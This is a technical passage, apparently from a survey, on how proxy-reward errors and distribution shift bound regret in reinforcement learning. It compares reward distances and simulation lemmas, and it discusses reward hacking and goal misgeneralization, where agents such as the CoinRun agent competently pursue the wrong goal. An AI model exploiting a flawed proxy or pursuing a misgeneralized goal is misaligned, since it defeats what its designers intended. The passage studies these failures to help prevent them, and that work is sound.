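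Suppose π always goes left in the original three-state process. The only action with a non-zero advantage is going right at S. Its advantage is −79.2 under the true reward and 19.8 under the proxy that assigns 1 to M. Normalization turns these values into −1 and 1, so the STARC distance, with half the L2 distance as the metric, is 1, the maximum. If Z is added as a third destination, the distance is 0.49 however rarely the training data reach M, because the calculation does not use a coverage distribution.

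Skalse and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. Let range(r) be the highest achievable true return minus the lowest, and let d be any STARC distance. For each environment there is a constant U such that, whenever the proxy ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J_r(π₁) − J_r(π₂) ≤ U × range(r) × d(r, r̂)

This covers the case where π₁ is π* and π₂ is π̂, but also training that stops halfway. There is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies that the proxy ranks in this way satisfies

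J_r(π₁) − J_r(π₂) ≥ L × range(r) × d(r, r̂)

The geometry of occupancy measures explains why such bounds exist. Each reward is a linear function on the polytope of possible occupancies. Up to constant factors, a STARC distance is the angle between the directions in which the proxy and true rewards increase across the polytope. If the angle is zero, the rewards rank all policies identically; otherwise, moving in some direction raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Any other distance with both properties can differ from a STARC distance only by constant factors.

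The constants can be large, though. Suppose an agent in a one-step task starts in state X with probability 0.999 and in state Y with probability 0.001, and has two actions in each. The true reward is 1 for the good action in Y and 0 otherwise. The proxy is the same, except that it also gives 0.01 for one of the actions in X. The STARC distance computed from advantages is about 0.005. But a policy that takes the rewarded action in X and the bad action in Y has a proxy return of 0.00999, while one that takes the other action in each state has a proxy return of 0.001. The first policy has the lowest possible true return and the second has the highest. So U is at least 200 here, and a distance of 0.005 doesn't rule out even the largest possible regret.

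The lower bound concerns the worst pair of policies, which need not include π̂. Suppose the agent can go to G, Z or M, and the proxy gives the correct reward for G and M but assigns 0.5 to Z. Then π̂ goes to G and has no regret, although the STARC distance is 0.21. The harmful pair is a policy that goes to G 62% of the time and to M otherwise, and a policy that always goes to Z. The proxy ranks the second policy slightly higher, although it earns no true reward. Designers therefore need a small distance if they want every proxy improvement to be safe, but not if they only care about the optimum. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a related result from "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking". For any finite set of policies whose occupancies do not lie on one line, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is not equivalent to it but never ranks two of those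 policies in the opposite order.

### The case against EPIC, and for it

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's regret bound is proportional to ‖r‖₂, which can be very large even when all policies have nearly the same return. For example, if both rewards in the three-state process also assign 1,000 to the impossible transition from M to G, that shared value dominates the correlation under uniform coverage, and the EPIC distance falls below 0.001. The returns do not change, so π̂ still loses the entire range, and the STARC distance is still 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that such cases exist in every environment, so no constant multiple of the EPIC distance bounds regret relative to the range for all rewards.

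For any transition probabilities, some pairs of rewards have a positive EPIC distance but rank all policies identically. DARD distance can also be positive without any disagreement about policies. In a cycle of three states where actions have no effect, this can happen for two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions, since each policy's return is the same under both.

Gleave and colleagues instead wanted a distance that designers can compute without knowing the transition probabilities, and that remains informative if the environment changes. A transition that is impossible in training may be possible at deployment, and its reward then matters. They also pointed out that no reward distance can bound regret from below in every environment. If the next state is random regardless of the agent's action, and rewards depend only on states, all policies have the same return, so regret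 is always zero.

This does not contradict the lower bound for STARC, because a STARC distance changes with the environment. With random transitions and state-based rewards, all advantages are zero, and so is the STARC distance between any two rewards. The result therefore applies only to that environment and discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that rewards with distance 0 under one discount factor can be far apart under another, however close the two factors are. For any threshold below 0.5, some pair of these rewards has a larger distance under the second factor. On their scale, a distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. A small change in the transition probabilities can have the same effect.

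The best evidence that STARC distances predict regret comes from small random processes. Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in processes with 32 states and 4 actions and computed each distance's correlation with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the value-based STARC distance with L2 norms. The results were less precise in Reacher, where they had to estimate distances from samples. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the actual distance is 0. The estimate for the reward's negative was 1.71, and the order of the rewards in between was as expected. Such estimates can rank proxies, but they are too inaccurate to use in a regret bound.

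### What each distance requires

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses a practical problem with EPIC and DARD. Both distances need averages over many combinations of states, and a dataset may lack most of these combinations. In one of the paper's simulations, all rewards were shaped versions of a constant, so canonicalization should have given the same value every time. It did when all transitions were present, but with about 77% missing, EPIC's canonical value for one transition had a standard deviation of 7.36.

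The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds further averages, chosen to cancel shaping while relying mostly on transitions that follow one another in the data. When the researchers used each distance to identify which agent a reward came from, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons. The gains were clearest for rewards to which the researchers had added shaping.

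Nyanhongo and colleagues also object to STARC's use of value functions, because a reward distance is supposed to avoid the computation needed to train a policy, and estimating a value function can take about as much. Skalse and colleagues had already addressed this objection by noting that the value function can be that of any fixed policy, such as a random one, and can be estimated from environment samples.

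| Distance | Changes it ignores | What one needs besides the two rewards | Regret guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | None | A distribution of states and actions | Upper bound, in units of reward |
| EPIC | Shaping, scale | γ and broad coverage, with reward values on impossible transitions | Upper bound relative to ‖r‖₂, in any environment |
| DARD | Shaping, scale | γ and a transition model | None proved |
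| SRRD | Shaping, scale | γ and sampled transitions | Upper bound |
| STARC | Shaping, scale, S′-redistribution | γ, access to the environment and the value function of one policy | Upper and lower bounds relative to the range, in that environment |

All of these distances also require the true reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which works because EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality. Designers can put extra effort into building one reference reward that is close to the true one, and compare many easily built proxies with it. Each proxy's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the reference plus the reference's distance from the true reward.

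If only human judgements are available, designers can compare rankings instead. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how often a reward orders pairs of trajectories as a person does. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) prefers it to testing trained policies, partly because it considers all trajectories, not only the highest-ranked ones. This is a weakness when estimating regret. In the process with Z, the coefficient is 0.95 when half of the trajectories go to G, 1% to M and the rest to Z. The proxy misorders only the rare pairs that involve M, but π̂ always goes to M.

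EPIC remains in use. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses it to score reward predictors, and *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning vision-language reward models reduced their EPIC distance from the true reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which benchmarks methods that use language models to write and revise reward code, found diminishing returns from further rounds. It suggests that later rounds mainly adjust the weights of existing reward terms, and cites an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence.

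The reward treated as the true one in such comparisons can itself be a poor standard. In two of the benchmark's simulated humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 learned policies achieved more than 75% of the task's built-in reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped facing backwards earned a comparable reward.

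## When deployment differs from training

The coverage bounds compare the states a policy visits with the states in the training data, and so far both have come from the same environment. But designers often collect labels in one environment and run the policy in another. A robot may learn in a simulator, or a chatbot's users may ask questions unlike those in its training data. Even an unchanged policy can then visit states that are rare in the training data.

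### Three sources of mismatch

The probability of a path s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, … is the probability of its first state, multiplied at each step by the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. Let μ̂, P̂ and π_0 be the start distribution, transition probabilities and policy that produced the training data, and let μ, P and π be those at deployment. The path's probability at deployment, divided by its probability in training, is

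[ μ(s_0) / μ̂(s_0) ] × Π_t [ π(a_t | s_t) / π_0(a_t | s_t) ] × Π_t [ P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) / P̂(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) ]

Mismatch can therefore come from the start states, the policy or the transition probabilities. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) discusses this ratio and adds two sources, changes in what the agent observes and in the reward. Neither arises here, because the agent sees the state and the true reward stays fixed.

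Small differences in the probability of each step multiply along a path. If every step is 1.05 times as likely at deployment as in training, a path of 100 steps is about 131 times as likely. Ratios of occupancies are usually much smaller, because an occupancy averages over all the paths that lead to a state.

Each source can produce nearly the same density ratio. The table starts from the policy that always goes left in the three-state process and makes one change at a time. The training data are the same as before, with 0.99% of the time spent in M.

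| Change | Occupancy of M | Density ratio at M | True return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts in M 10% of the time | 0.1 | 10.1 | 71.28 | 0 |
| Going left leads to M 10% of the time | 0.099 | 10 | 71.28 | 0 |
| The policy goes right 10% of the time | 0.099 | 10 | 71.28 | 7.92 |

A proxy that assigns 1 to M overestimates the return by about 10 in every row. But only the change of policy causes regret, because no policy could do better than 71.28 in the other two environments. A large density ratio is a sign that the proxy may be unreliable, but it doesn't show whether the environment has changed. Wibowo and colleagues make a similar point about learned policies, which often differ from the policy that generated the data simply because training has improved them. They also found that the ranking of learning algorithms depends on which component changes, so success under one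 kind of change is weak evidence of success under another.

### A new policy for the old proxy

Suppose the designers keep the proxy but optimize a new policy in the deployment environment. The earlier regret bounds still apply, with the optimal policies and their occupancies now computed from the deployment environment's transition probabilities. Only the reward error under those occupancies matters. A uniform error of ε therefore still limits regret to 2ε/(1−γ), but a small average error on the training distribution may no longer give a useful bound, because the new occupancies can differ greatly from that distribution.

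Suppose a locked door keeps the agent out of M during training, so that going right leaves it in S. The proxy assigns 1 to M and is correct elsewhere. In training, the optimal policy for the proxy goes left and has no regret. If the door is open at deployment and the designers optimize again, the new policy goes right and loses 79.2. *GIFT* (2026) describes this risk for robots, whose learned rewards may be misleading in states that training did not cover.

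A proxy can also fail when transition probabilities change, even if the data cover every state. For example, suppose a proxy adds the earlier potential shaping to the true reward (99 for going right at S and −1 for each step in M), but is written as a function of state and action only. This proxy ranks all policies correctly in the training environment.

Suppose that at deployment, going right leads to G half of the time. The true return of going right rises from 0 to 39.6. Its proxy return is 99 + 39.6 − 49.5 = 89.1, because the agent always receives the bonus but incurs the later penalties only half of the time. This exceeds the 79.2 for going left, so the new policy goes right and has a regret of 39.6. A proxy that gave the bonus only on arrival in M would have avoided this, since shaping based on the actual next state cancels under any transition probabilities.

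*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a more general result about S′-redistribution, which can change the reward for each next state but preserves an action's average reward. Suppose that in training an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability and has a true reward of 0. If the data reveal only the average, the learned reward could be 10 for A and −10 for B. If A becomes 60% likely at deployment, the average becomes 2, and scaling the two learned rewards could make it any value. When the transition probabilities change in enough states, such data leave the reward at deployment essentially unconstrained. Restricting the proxy to states and actions prevents this ambiguity, but not the one in the shaping example.

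Data from several environments can narrow the set of possible rewards. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies rewards inferred from experts who act under different transition probabilities. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses the transition probabilities for each new demonstration. The learner looks for a reward whose optimal policies, computed afresh in each environment of a given set, have small regret under the true reward even in the worst environment. The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features.

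### The old policy in a new environment

Designers often deploy a trained policy without optimizing it again. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the "reality gap", the difference between a simulator and the real environment, from the "performance gap", the difference in how well one policy performs in each. Regret differs from both because it compares the policy with the best policy for the real environment.

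Let M̂ be the training process, with reward r̂ and transition probabilities P̂, and let M be the deployment process, with r and P. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The policy π̂ is optimal in M̂ and π* is optimal in M. Regret splits into the same three parts as before, with M̂ in the role of the proxy, and the middle part is again at most zero. The simulation lemma limits the underestimate of π* and the overestimate of π̂ to ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²) each, where ε_R and ε_T are the largest reward and transition errors. Adding the two gives

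J_M(π*) − J_M(π̂) ≤ 2ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(1−γ)²

The transition term remains even if the proxy is perfect. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward everywhere, and the agent in S can also go to a state Z worth 0.75 per step. The trained policy goes to G, which returns 79.2 in training. At deployment the agent slips from G to M with probability 0.001 per step, which lowers this return to 72.07. Going to Z would return 74.25, so the trained policy has a regret of 2.18. A policy optimized at deployment would go to Z and have no regret.

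The bound for this slip is 19.8, twice the earlier bound on the error in one policy's value. A reward error of 0.099 everywhere would contribute the same amount. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives a version of the lemma whose transition term is proportional to the largest possible reward. The largest possible reward here is 0.8, which reduces the bound to 15.84.

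The tight version of the lemma that Lobel and Parr prove improves the bound for larger errors. In each step, the two processes move at most a fraction ε_T/2 of the agent's probability to different states. After t steps, the distributions of the agent's state therefore still overlap by at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. Summing over time limits the error in one policy's value to

1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

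The classical lemma is the linear approximation to this formula for small errors. With a slip probability of 0.02, doubling the tight formula gives a regret bound of 133, compared with 396 from the classical lemma. Both exceed the maximum of 100, because doubling allows for the worst error in both policies' values.

If the start distributions also differ, the same argument adds a term ‖μ − μ̂‖₁/(1−γ) to the bound, where ‖μ − μ̂‖₁ is their L1 distance. This term often overstates the added regret. If only the start states change and π̂ acts optimally from every state, its regret is zero. But training rewards good actions only in states the agent reaches, so the policy may act badly elsewhere.

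The worst-case transition error is also a crude measure, because the exact simulation lemma averages the error over the states each policy visits. *Lifetime policy reuse and the importance of task capacity* (2021) accordingly finds that a near-optimal policy stays near-optimal if the transitions are very similar in the important states, but not in general.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) uses such an average for a chatbot that moves from simulated users to real ones. The difference between the distributions of simulated and real conversations grows by at most the simulator's error on real conversations each turn. If that error is 0.02 in L1 distance, the difference after 20 turns is at most 0.4, so up to 20% of the probability is on the wrong conversations.

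Whether it is better to keep the old policy depends on which part of the training process was wrong.

| Change at deployment | Proxy | Regret of the old policy | Regret of a new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent slips from G to M with probability 0.001 | Correct everywhere | 2.18 | 0 |
| The door to M is open | Assigns 1 to M | 0 | 79.2 |

### Prompts and responses

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns from a reward fitted to human judgements. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) treats each response as a single action. The prompt is then the start state and there are no later transitions, so training and deployment can differ only in the prompts and the policy. The training data pair prompts from one distribution with responses from a reference policy π_ref. At deployment, the prompts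 may come from another distribution, and the trained policy π writes the responses.

Tang and colleagues show that a policy's proxy reward differs from its true reward by at most the root mean square training error times √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. This factor is the earlier coverage coefficient C_2. Their objective also penalizes distance from the reference policy, but the penalty is the same under both rewards, so it cancels.

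The coefficient is at most C_prompt × C_policy. C_prompt is the root mean square ratio of new to old prompt probabilities. C_policy is the largest value, across prompts, of the root mean square ratio of new to old response probabilities.

Suppose 90% of the training prompts are general questions and 10% are medical ones, but users ask equal numbers of each. Then

C_prompt = √( 0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1 ) = 1.67

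Suppose also that for every prompt, training raises the probability of one response from 0.01 to 0.5, and the other responses share the rest in their old proportions. Then

C_policy = √( 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 ) = 5.03

The product is 8.38, so if the proxy's root mean square training error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound on its average error at deployment is 0.42. The largest average error possible in this example is about 0.36, because no single error can exceed 1.

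Taking the largest value over prompts can also loosen the bound. The product is 8.38 whether the policy changes only on medical questions or only on general ones, but the exact coefficient would be 7.96 in the first case and 3.08 in the second. The permitted error would be 0.40 and 0.15, respectively.

Comparing two policies requires the permitted error for each. The reference policy has a C_policy of 1, so its permitted error is 1.67 × 0.05 = 0.083. If the trained policy has at least as much proxy reward as the reference policy, its true reward can be lower by at most 0.083 + 0.42, or about 0.50.

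Applying the bound requires knowing the proxy's error relative to the true reward. Tang and colleagues note that this error usually can't be observed directly from pairwise preferences. Their full guarantee also has terms for the limited number of test prompts and responses. Those terms shrink with more testing, but the reward-shift term does not, because the tests use the learned reward.

### Rewards that agree throughout training

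Tang and colleagues assume that every prompt and response that can occur at deployment has nonzero probability in the training data. If any has zero probability, its density ratio is infinite. In the locked-door example, the training error is zero and the ratio at M is infinite for a policy that goes there, so their product does not bound the loss.

A weaker bound still holds when some state-action pairs never occur in training. Let U be the set of those pairs. Coverage coefficients can bound the error outside U as before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error inside U can change a policy's return by at most d^π(U)/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the maximum possible return is 100. A policy that spends 5% of its time in U has at most 5 of unverified return, while the policy that goes through the open door has at most 99.

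The same ambiguity can arise when the training reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end. The researchers then placed it at random and left the reward unchanged. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

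They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal. On the training levels, the same behaviour reaches both the coin and the right-hand end, so training could not separate the two goals. In the bound for an unchanged policy, the reward error is zero and the coin's position is part of the start state. The training and test levels share almost no start states, so the start term is close to its maximum of 2/(1−γ) and gives no information. Optimizing a new policy on the test levels would remove the problem, since the reward there is correct.

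The part of the agent's network that estimates future reward, called the critic, gave high estimates at the end of the level in further tests, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept moving right in all 114 trials, although the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

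Success rates alone can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent did so in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The paper suggests that the small difference may just mean that the standard agent avoids hazards better.

### How much coverage is enough?

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse how large this share has to be. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal loses more than C in return under the true goal. In other levels, pursuing the wrong goal loses no return under the true one. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training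 levels and a larger share β of deployment levels, and returns lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose training finds a policy whose average regret is at most ε. If α ≤ ε, that policy may pursue the wrong goal in every level. Its regret is at most 1 in a fraction α of training levels and 0 in the rest, so its average training regret is at most α ≤ ε. At deployment, its average regret exceeds βC. For example, if α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, a policy with a training regret of 0.01 can have a deployment regret above 0.5.

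A change of measure gives the matching upper bound. If the relative frequencies of levels within each group stay the same, no level becomes more than β/α times as common, so deployment regret is at most εβ/α. With ε = 0.01 and β = 1, the bound is 0.1 when α = 0.1 and 1, the largest possible regret, when α = 0.01.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing worst-case regret instead. An adversary chooses the distribution of levels that maximizes the policy's regret, and training minimizes that maximum. Since the policy can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum therefore has regret of at most ε under every distribution of those levels, whatever α is.

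The experiments used three mazes with a mouse. In one, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner during training, so the agent could wrongly learn to go to the corner. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced goal misgeneralization in two of the mazes until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, and in the third until about 1%. The regret-based methods collected levels on which the agent seemed to do badly and trained on those. In the corner maze, all of these methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some needed fewer.

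The strongest method succeeded at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%, but it used the exact best return for each level, which is rarely available. When it had to estimate the best return from the agent's own experience, it did worse than ordinary training in a maze with keys and chests. The agent seldom achieved a high return there by chance, so regret was hard to estimate.

The guarantee requires that training can reach the distinguishing levels and that the reward there is correct. When no distinguishing levels occurred in training, the methods could find them only if they were also allowed to create new levels by editing old ones. If the proxy were wrong, the approach would fail entirely. In the process with the door, minimizing worst-case regret under r̂ would train the agent on levels with an open door and teach it to go right.

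### Behaviour where the bound is infinite

An infinite bound means that the training data don't rule out an outcome as bad as the reward's range allows, but it doesn't mean that such an outcome is likely. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level also collected coins elsewhere in the level. The density ratio for those positions is infinite, yet the agents generalized as intended. Which goal an agent learns depends on the network and the training algorithm, neither of which appears in the bound.

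An agent can behave predictably even when the bound is infinite. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. They then placed the agents in mazes with two objects, where training had never rewarded choosing one over the other. For each agent, they fitted one score per object. In about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

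The preferences also depended systematically on the agents' training history. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents trained on one goal and then another still valued features of the first goal. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the sequence of training tasks. Their mazes are simple, so the result shows that such predictions are possible but not how well they would work for larger systems. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built language models in which the policies that score best in training behave very differently on other inputs.

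Coherent behaviour can be more harmful than random behaviour. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach very bad states, while an incompetent one mainly causes accidents. In CoinRun the worst outcome is a missed coin, so the experiment shows the mechanism but not how much harm it could cause.

The agent may also give no sign that it is in an unfamiliar situation. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help. This consistently improved its performance, but when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, it asked only after it had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, which would explain why those methods could not detect that the coin had moved.

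## How the loss grows with the discount horizon

Most of the bounds so far contain the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), at least once. The table shows how γ affects the regret in the three-state process. As before, the training policy goes right 1% of the time and the proxy assigns 1 to M.

| γ | Effective horizon | Regret | Regret × (1−γ) | Density ratio at M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.2 | 0.72 | 100 |
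| 0.99 | 100 | 79.2 | 0.792 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 799.2 | 0.7992 | 100 |

The always-right policy makes one bad decision and then loses 0.8 at every later step, so its regret is 0.8γ/(1−γ). Multiplying by 1−γ gives the average loss per step, 0.8γ, which hardly changes as γ approaches 1. The density ratio stays at 100 because both policies take one step to reach M, and the training policy goes there one hundredth as often.

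### One factor for reward errors, two for transition errors

The uniform bound for reward errors, 2ε/(1−γ), is a loss of up to 2ε per step summed over the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). Its single horizon factor appears only because returns are sums over steps, so papers that multiply returns by 1−γ state the bound as 2ε.

Transition errors build up over time. Suppose a model puts at most ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next states at each step. After t steps, up to tε_T/2 of the probability may be in the wrong place, and each misplaced unit can cost up to 1 in reward at that step. The discounted total is

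Σ_t γ^t × tε_T/2 = γε_T / (2(1−γ)²)

which is the transition term of the classical simulation lemma. Dividing by the horizon removes only one of the two factors, so the bound per step still grows with the horizon.

In the earlier example, the agent slips from G to M with probability 0.001 per step. The slip lowers the return of always going left by 0.064 at γ = 0.9 and by 7.13 at γ = 0.99, about 111 times as much. But a reward error of 0.001 in every state would change the return by 0.01 at γ = 0.9 and by 0.1 at γ = 0.99, a factor of 10.

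### The tight simulation lemma

The sum above overstates the drift over long horizons because it counts some probability as misplaced more than once. With ε_T = 0.02, the total misplaced probability reaches 1 after 100 steps and then exceeds 1, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr trace the looseness of the classical bound to this double counting, which matters most when ε_T is larger than 1−γ. Their tight lemma, used above for a policy in a new environment, instead tracks the probability that is still in the right place.

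Define the overlap of two distributions p and p̂ as the sum over states of the smaller of the two probabilities. It equals 1 − ‖p − p̂‖₁/2, so identical distributions have overlap 1 and distributions with no state in common have overlap 0. Now run the same policy in the real process and in the model, from the same start, and let m_t(s) be the smaller of the two probabilities of being in s at step t. Both processes have at least m_t(s) in s. Of this amount, both send at least a fraction min(P(s′|s), P̂(s′|s)) to s′, where P and P̂ are the transition probabilities under the policy. Hence

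m_{t+1}(s′) ≥ Σ_s m_t(s) min(P(s′|s), P̂(s′|s))

Summing over s′ turns the last factor into the overlap of the two next-state distributions, which is at least 1 − ε_T/2 for every s. Each step therefore keeps at least this fraction of the existing overlap, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t.

The rest of the proof turns overlap into value. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most ε_R. At step t, let o_t be the overlap. On the overlapping part, the two processes' rewards differ by at most ε_R. On the remainder, one process earns at most 1 and the other at least 0. The expected rewards at that step differ by at most

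(1 − o_t) + o_t ε_R = 1 − (1−ε_R) o_t

Substituting the lower bound for o_t and adding the discounted steps gives the tight lemma:

|J_M(π) − J_M̂(π)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

The table compares it with the classical bound for ε_R = 0.01 and ε_T = 0.02.

| γ | Largest possible return | Classical bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50.3 |
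| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 910 |

At γ = 0.9 the two nearly agree, but at γ = 0.99 the classical bound already equals the largest possible return, so it gives no information.

Lobel and Parr show that no smaller bound holds under the same conditions. In their example, a state gives a reward of 1 per step and always leads back to itself. The model gives that state a reward of 1 − ε_R and, with probability ε_T/2 per step, moves the agent permanently to a state with no reward. With the numbers above and γ = 0.99, the true value is 100 and the modelled value is 49.7. The transition error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

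They also give a version for undiscounted tasks that last exactly H steps. For H = 100 and the same errors, the difference is at most 50.5 by the classical argument and at most 37.2 by the overlap argument.

The improvement is smaller for regret because the regret bound is twice as large, at 100.6, which is again just over the maximum of 100. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes the tightness result as a sign that further progress has to come from how designers train the simulator, since a sharper analysis of the same error would barely improve the bound. One option is to make the simulator accurate in the states that the relevant policies visit.

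Overlap is also the wrong measure for many continuous problems. If a robot's true and predicted positions differ by a millimetre, the two deterministic next-state distributions have no overlap, so ε_T is 2 and the lemma is uninformative. Bounds for such problems use the distance between predicted and actual states, which can grow exponentially. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this distance at roughly εL^H/(L−1) after H steps for L > 1, where ε is the error of one prediction and L is the largest factor by which one step can magnify an existing error. With L = 1.1, an error of 0.01 per step can reach about 11.6 after 50 steps, compared with 0.5 for L = 1.

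*On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives the corresponding simulation lemma for deterministic transitions. The bound again multiplies the reward error by 1/(1−γ). It multiplies the prediction error by both 1/(1−γ) and 1/(1−γL), where L now includes how the policy reacts to the wrongly predicted state. At γ = 0.99, the extra factor is 100 for L = 1 but about 2 for L = 0.5, when each error shrinks by half at every step. The second horizon factor is therefore avoidable if errors shrink over time without correction. The lemma does not apply if γL is 1 or more.

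### Drift from small changes in the policy

A change in the policy can shift how much time the agent spends in each state, just as a change in the transition probabilities can. Suppose that in the three-state process the agent can leave G for M at any time, and can't go back. One policy goes left and stays in G. Another does the same but leaves G with probability 0.01 at each step. At γ = 0.99, the first policy spends 99% of its discounted time in G and the second only 49.7%. This 1% change in actions moves about half of the occupancy to M and lowers the return from 79.2 to 39.8.

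The overlap argument shows that this is nearly the worst case. If two policies differ by at most δ in every state, meaning that they put at most δ of their probability on different actions, their state distributions overlap by at least (1−δ)^t after t steps. Averaging with the discount weights, the moved share of occupancy is at most

1 − (1−γ)/(1−γ(1−δ))

which is 49.7% for δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

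An older linear bound is much looser. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, proves that the share of state occupancy that moves is at most γ/(1−γ) times the difference between the two policies' actions, averaged over the states the first policy visits. The changed actions can misplace only a limited amount of probability in each step, but the proof counts every misplaced unit for a whole effective horizon. If the policies differ by 1% in every state and γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 × 0.01 = 99%.

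The linear bound remains useful because it depends on the average difference. The always-left and always-right policies differ completely at S and nowhere else. Since S has an occupancy of 1%, the average difference is also 1%, and the bound of 99% is exact because all the time spent in G moves to M. A small average change in behaviour doesn't guarantee a small change in occupancy, because the change can be concentrated on the one decision that determines everything afterwards.

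Achiam uses the lemma to bound how much a policy update can reduce the return. The penalty for changing the policy contains two horizon factors, one from the length of the sum and one from the drift in occupancy.

### Density ratios of distant states

In the three-state process, the training policy needs only one unusual action to reach M. Suppose instead that M lies at the end of a corridor. The agent has to go right n times in a row to reach it, and going left at any point sends the agent to G permanently. The corridor itself gives no reward. The training policy goes right with probability p at every step.

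The always-right policy reaches M after n steps and has occupancy γ^n there. The training policy reaches M with probability p^n and has occupancy γ^n p^n. The density ratio is therefore p^(−n), which is 100,000 for p = 0.1 and n = 5. At γ = 0.99, only about one in 105,000 randomly drawn labels would be for M. The average error on the training data is below 0.00001, but a policy that goes right still loses the full 79.2.

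The discount factor cancels in this ratio, but it determines how far the optimized policy will go to reach a flaw. Under the proxy, going through the corridor returns γ^n/(1−γ), and going left immediately returns 0.8γ/(1−γ). The corridor therefore has the higher proxy return if γ^(n−1) exceeds 0.8. The table gives the longest corridor for which this holds, with p = 0.1.

| γ | Longest corridor | Density ratio at M | Regret |
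|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 steps | 10³ | 7.2 |
| 0.99 | 23 steps | 10²³ | 79.2 |
| 0.999 | 224 steps | 10²²⁴ | 799.2 |

The length of the corridor grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon, so the largest relevant density ratio grows exponentially with it. This matters much more than the one or two horizon factors in the bounds. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) similarly notes that evaluating a policy that always goes right can take exponentially many trajectories if the policy that collects the data keeps some minimum probability of going left in every state. In the tree that Chen and Jiang describe, the ratio grows exponentially even for the best training distribution.

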